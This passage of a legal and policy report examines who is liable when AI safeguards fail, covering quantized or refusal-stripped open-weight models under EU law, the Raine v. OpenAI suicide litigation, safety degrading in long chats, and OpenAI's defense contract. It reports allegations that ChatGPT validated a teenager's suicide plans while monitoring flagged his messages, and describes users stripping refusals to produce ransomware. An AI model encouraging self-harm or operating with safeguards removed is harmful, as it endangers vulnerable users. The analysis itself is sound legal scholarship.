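If the original provider had made this version, it would be the same model under the AI Act, and the provider's duties would cover the loss of refusals. A different company that made it would be far below the one-third line, but might still become the provider by selling the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg think that a firm called Prompt Company would become the provider if it used a name such as "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". If they are right, the company's duties could depend more on the name it chose than on how dangerous the copy is.

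The company is probably a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive if it sells the copy under its own name or trademark. Otherwise, its status depends on whether quantization was a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that this term should mean the same in both laws. The Commission's one-third threshold could then protect the seller, although they want a broader test that considers risk. The Commission expressly limits its guidelines to the AI Act, so a court doesn't have to apply the threshold in a liability case.

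Under the directive's definition, the change may not count as substantial if the original developer's risk assessment foresaw 4-bit copies that refuse less. A careful assessment could therefore make it harder to hold the seller responsible as a modifier.

The comparison that Hacker and Holweg recommend would help a court decide which company caused the problem. Experts would give the original and the quantized copy the same requests. If only the copy complies at a meaningful rate, the modification is the likely cause. The seller couldn't easily argue that the defect lay in an unaffected part, because quantization changes nearly every weight. Nor could it easily claim that the defect was undiscoverable, since researchers have documented safety losses from quantization and a basic refusal test would reveal them.

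### A user strips a downloaded model

Criminal law is the main remedy against a person who downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it to write ransomware. The AI Act's duties don't apply to purely personal use, and a private person who keeps the altered copy isn't supplying a model to anyone. Publishing the copy for free may also fall outside both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive if it isn't part of a commercial activity. A business that sells access to such a copy, as some already do, could become a manufacturer under the directive.

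Victims may prefer to claim against the original developer, which is easier to find and has more money. They could argue that the developer knew its model's refusals would be easy to remove. Hacker and Holweg cite courts in Germany and the United States that have held manufacturers responsible for some foreseeable misuse. The developer also couldn't rely on the defense that scientists were unable to discover the defect, because researchers have published evidence of it since 2023.

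However, the developer has good arguments against liability, because the user changed the model outside the developer's control and the released version refused the request. Under the comparison test, responsibility would fall on the person who made the change. The developer could add that no known training method reliably prevents such changes, so people aren't entitled to expect a model to resist them. Publishing corrected weights wouldn't help the victim, but the developer wouldn't be liable merely because the user kept the old ones.

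The comparison test is less convincing here than in the quantization case. It shows that the released model refused, but the victim's complaint is that the refusals were never going to last. A court would have to decide whether the durability of a safeguard is part of the safety that people can expect from an open-weight model. The developer's strongest evidence would be a pre-release test showing that the model added little danger even without its refusals. If the test showed the opposite and the developer published the weights anyway, the victim would have a much better case.

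## United States: Raine v. OpenAI, state law and defense contracts

The United States has no national law like the European Union's AI Act or its new liability rules. Who is responsible when a safeguard fails depends mostly on state law and contracts. U.S. courts are only beginning to apply ordinary product liability law to chatbots.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26, 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's plans, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them.

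The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over a failure to warn. Two more are for negligence on the same grounds, which, unlike strict liability, requires proof that the company was careless. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the harms Adam could have sued over had he lived.

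Part of the parents' case concerns a wrapper, OpenAI's monitoring software. They allege that it flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a related allegation, that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

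In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had also weakened the model's trained-in safety before Adam died. OpenAI's early guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The parents say that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. It said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. OpenAI also said Adam had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid bypassing safety measures. The parents' lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it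 to work.

Both sides' accounts of the chats could be true, because a model can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer on another occasion. OpenAI can use the good answers to argue that it warned Adam and that other things caused his death, but they don't show that the safeguards worked when he most needed them.

### Safety training in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most." The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

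Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's reliability never changed. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 1% over 10 replies and 95% over 3,000 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). In the problem OpenAI described, the chance for each reply also rises as the conversation gets longer.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail. One possibility is that safety training relies mostly on short examples, so the model gets little practice refusing after hundreds of friendly messages. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured in therapy-like chats may also contribute. A classifier that scores each exchange separately avoids this problem because the same text gets the same score regardless of the conversation's length, but it can miss a danger that becomes clear only over several weeks.

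OpenAI has since added safeguards of both kinds:

- **Parental controls**, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link to a teenager's account, limit its hours, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. A teenager can unlink the account, although OpenAI then notifies the parent.
- **Routing** sends some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which OpenAI says follows its safety guidelines more consistently.
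- **Retraining** in October 2025 reduced unwanted answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, by OpenAI's own estimate. The company also reported that the new model was more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

A later lawsuit disputes whether these measures are enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended a conversation about suicide nor alerted emergency services, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court has not tested these allegations. It will matter which model Mathias was using and which of the new safeguards were active on his account.

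### Where the litigation stands

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death. The main development so far is that the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated the Raine case with others from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles after a hearing on January 30, 2026. In California, coordination allows similar lawsuits from different counties to be assigned to one judge.

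The consolidation order covered twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion for the order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), described eight of those cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 cases.

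The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this litigation will rewrite product liability law for AI. It might, but the coordination order decides only where the cases proceed. A related federal ruling of April 13, 2026, is similarly limited. The judge refused to pause that lawsuit because the state proceedings might not resolve all of its issues, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

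Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They also argue that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent.

A claim about misleading statements depends more on what OpenAI told the public than on whether ChatGPT was defective. A provider that advertises a safeguard without mentioning that it weakens in long conversations could be vulnerable to such a claim, even if nobody could have built a better safeguard at the time.

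### Garcia and the meaning of "product"

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and strict product liability generally applies only to products. The best-known ruling on this question is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google, among others, in federal court in Florida.

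On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Google remained in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component, the underlying model, and had helped build it into the app. A court might therefore hold model suppliers responsible along with the company whose name is on the product.

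In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case ended without a verdict or an appeals court ruling. Conway had assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do when deciding whether a claim can go forward. A Florida trial judge's decision also doesn't bind Judge Schulman in California.

A California judge has drawn a similar line between design and content in lawsuits against social media companies. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Judge Kuhl thought a jury could consider whether features like infinite scroll contributed to users' harm. The companies argued that they weren't responsible for what other people posted. This distinction helps the Raines, who can describe a missing safeguard as a design feature. But ChatGPT's answers are also the direct source of the alleged harm, so design and content are harder to separate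 than on a social network.

### A wrapper that was available but not used

California uses two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, if the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had.

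An unused wrapper fits the second test well. An injured person usually has difficulty proving that a company could have trained a safer model, because that might require an expensive experiment with an uncertain result. A wrapper requires no change to the model. If OpenAI already ran software that detected self-harm and already blocked other kinds of requests, as the Raines allege, it would have trouble arguing that connecting the two was infeasible or too expensive.

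OpenAI's better argument is that ending every conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent could leave some people alone at a dangerous moment. It would also cut off people whom the software had misunderstood, such as a novelist or a worried friend. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had such conversations each week.

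The Raines could reply that, short of ending the conversation, a wrapper could pass it to a more careful model, show a crisis line, or alert a parent. If the complaint's figures are right, a wrapper that ignored every message below 90% confidence could still have intervened 23 times.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the wrapper would probably have made a difference. OpenAI might argue that someone whose chat had ended would have opened a new one or turned to another service. An alert to a parent would be harder to get around this way than a blocked answer.

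OpenAI's later safeguards could become evidence against it. In California, people generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore try to use the parental controls to show that a safer design had been feasible. Federal courts exclude such evidence when it is offered to prove negligence or a design defect, so the controls could count for more in state court in San Francisco than in federal court there.

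If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims could fail, but the negligence claims might survive. The unused wrapper would then bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. A missing filter isn't always a defect. A company that tested a classifier and rejected it because it blocked too many harmless conversations would have a much better defense than one that never looked into using one.

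### Who is responsible along the chain

Two California statutes and a federal bill assign some responsibility to companies that develop, modify or deploy AI.

| Measure | Status | Companies covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
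| AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Developers and deployers | Would create a federal product liability claim for AI |

SB 53 applies only to the very largest models, with a computation threshold ten times the one at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their published frameworks, but the law doesn't require any particular safeguard. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

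Under SB 53, a provider that promised a bioweapons classifier in its framework couldn't quietly abandon it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Victims can't sue under the law, and it wouldn't cover a death like Adam Raine's, because a single suicide falls far below its definition of catastrophe. It also doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes or quantizes someone else's model, unless the company's own training uses enough computation.

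California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, deals more directly with such deaths. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and it lets injured users sue. Lawmakers have thus partly settled whether those products need a safeguard. A general assistant like ChatGPT may count as a companion chatbot, depending on how it behaves and how people use it.

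AB 316 bars one defense and leaves most others available. If a company sells a quantized model that no longer refuses to write ransomware, neither that company nor the original developer can escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. Each can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that the other company was more at fault. The statute names developers, modifiers and users but doesn't divide responsibility among them.

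The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would go further by letting people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Broadly, a substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer didn't authorize or anticipate.

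Under that approach, a startup that removes an open model's refusals and sells the result would probably take on a developer's liability. A company that deploys the original model without a recommended classifier is a harder case, since it hasn't changed the model. As under the European directive, though, a modifier could claim that the developer had anticipated the change. A court could keep that claim from succeeding by asking whether the developer had authorized the change.

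The bill is not law, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. It would set minimum protections and allow states to adopt stronger ones.

### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers from both parties had just released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

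Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court decision, so neither the executive order nor the draft bill has displaced SB 53 or AB 316. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI wants Congress to replace state laws with one national standard, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is at least as strong.

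### A voluntary review that leaves out open models

Federal review of new models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026). Agencies must create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

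The administration finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Public knowledge of its contents comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models (*Scoop*, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The executive order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption apparently originated in the unpublished framework.

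Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so for durability, a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a hosted one, which is the reverse of the framework's approach.

There are practical reasons for the government to exempt open models, but they don't make the models any safer. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and have little cause to cooperate with a voluntary American program. If only American developers delayed their open releases, users might turn to Chinese models instead.

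Critics also doubt that the program is voluntary for the companies it does cover. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only." The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after a government directive on export controls, gives companies a reason to cooperate, although a developer may formally decline the review.

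### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

A powerful customer such as the US military can try to negotiate the removal of a safeguard. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply models for classified work. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a description of OpenAI's deal as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected."

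OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will provide its models only through the cloud and won't install them on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). It says OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards around the models, and can run and update classifiers itself. The company also says it won't supply models without safety training or with the guardrails off. Under the agreement, OpenAI engineers with security clearances will work with the government, and OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

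The cloud requirement supports the other promises, because the department never holds the weights and has to ask OpenAI to change a safeguard.

OpenAI says it won't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. But the contract language it published permits "all lawful purposes," and the restrictions in that language mostly refer to existing law and policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Defense Department policy requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, which regulates such weapons but doesn't ban them all.

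Critics focused on surveillance. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued that the contract would still allow it, because the contract relies on compliance with Executive Order 12333, which governs much foreign intelligence gathering, and such gathering can pick up Americans' communications. On March 2 OpenAI announced additional language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The new wording answers part of the criticism, but words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about information the department collects incidentally.

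OpenAI says that the contract holds the department to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later changes them. The published passages only partly support this, because they give a date for the weapons directive but none for the "applicable law" and department policy they also mention.

The published contract language covers how the department may use the models but not who controls the safeguards. OpenAI has described the cloud-only rule and its control of its safety stack, but the public hasn't seen those clauses. OpenAI has a clear interest in presenting the deal as strict, and outsiders can't check how a dispute over a blocked request would end.

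OpenAI's full discretion over the safeguards also lets it relax them. OpenAI says it is unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and it has some reason to keep that promise to protect its reputation. The department could still press for a looser classifier at the next renewal. The agreement also covers only the models OpenAI hosts for the department. Like anyone else, the department can download gpt-oss and run it without OpenAI's classifiers.
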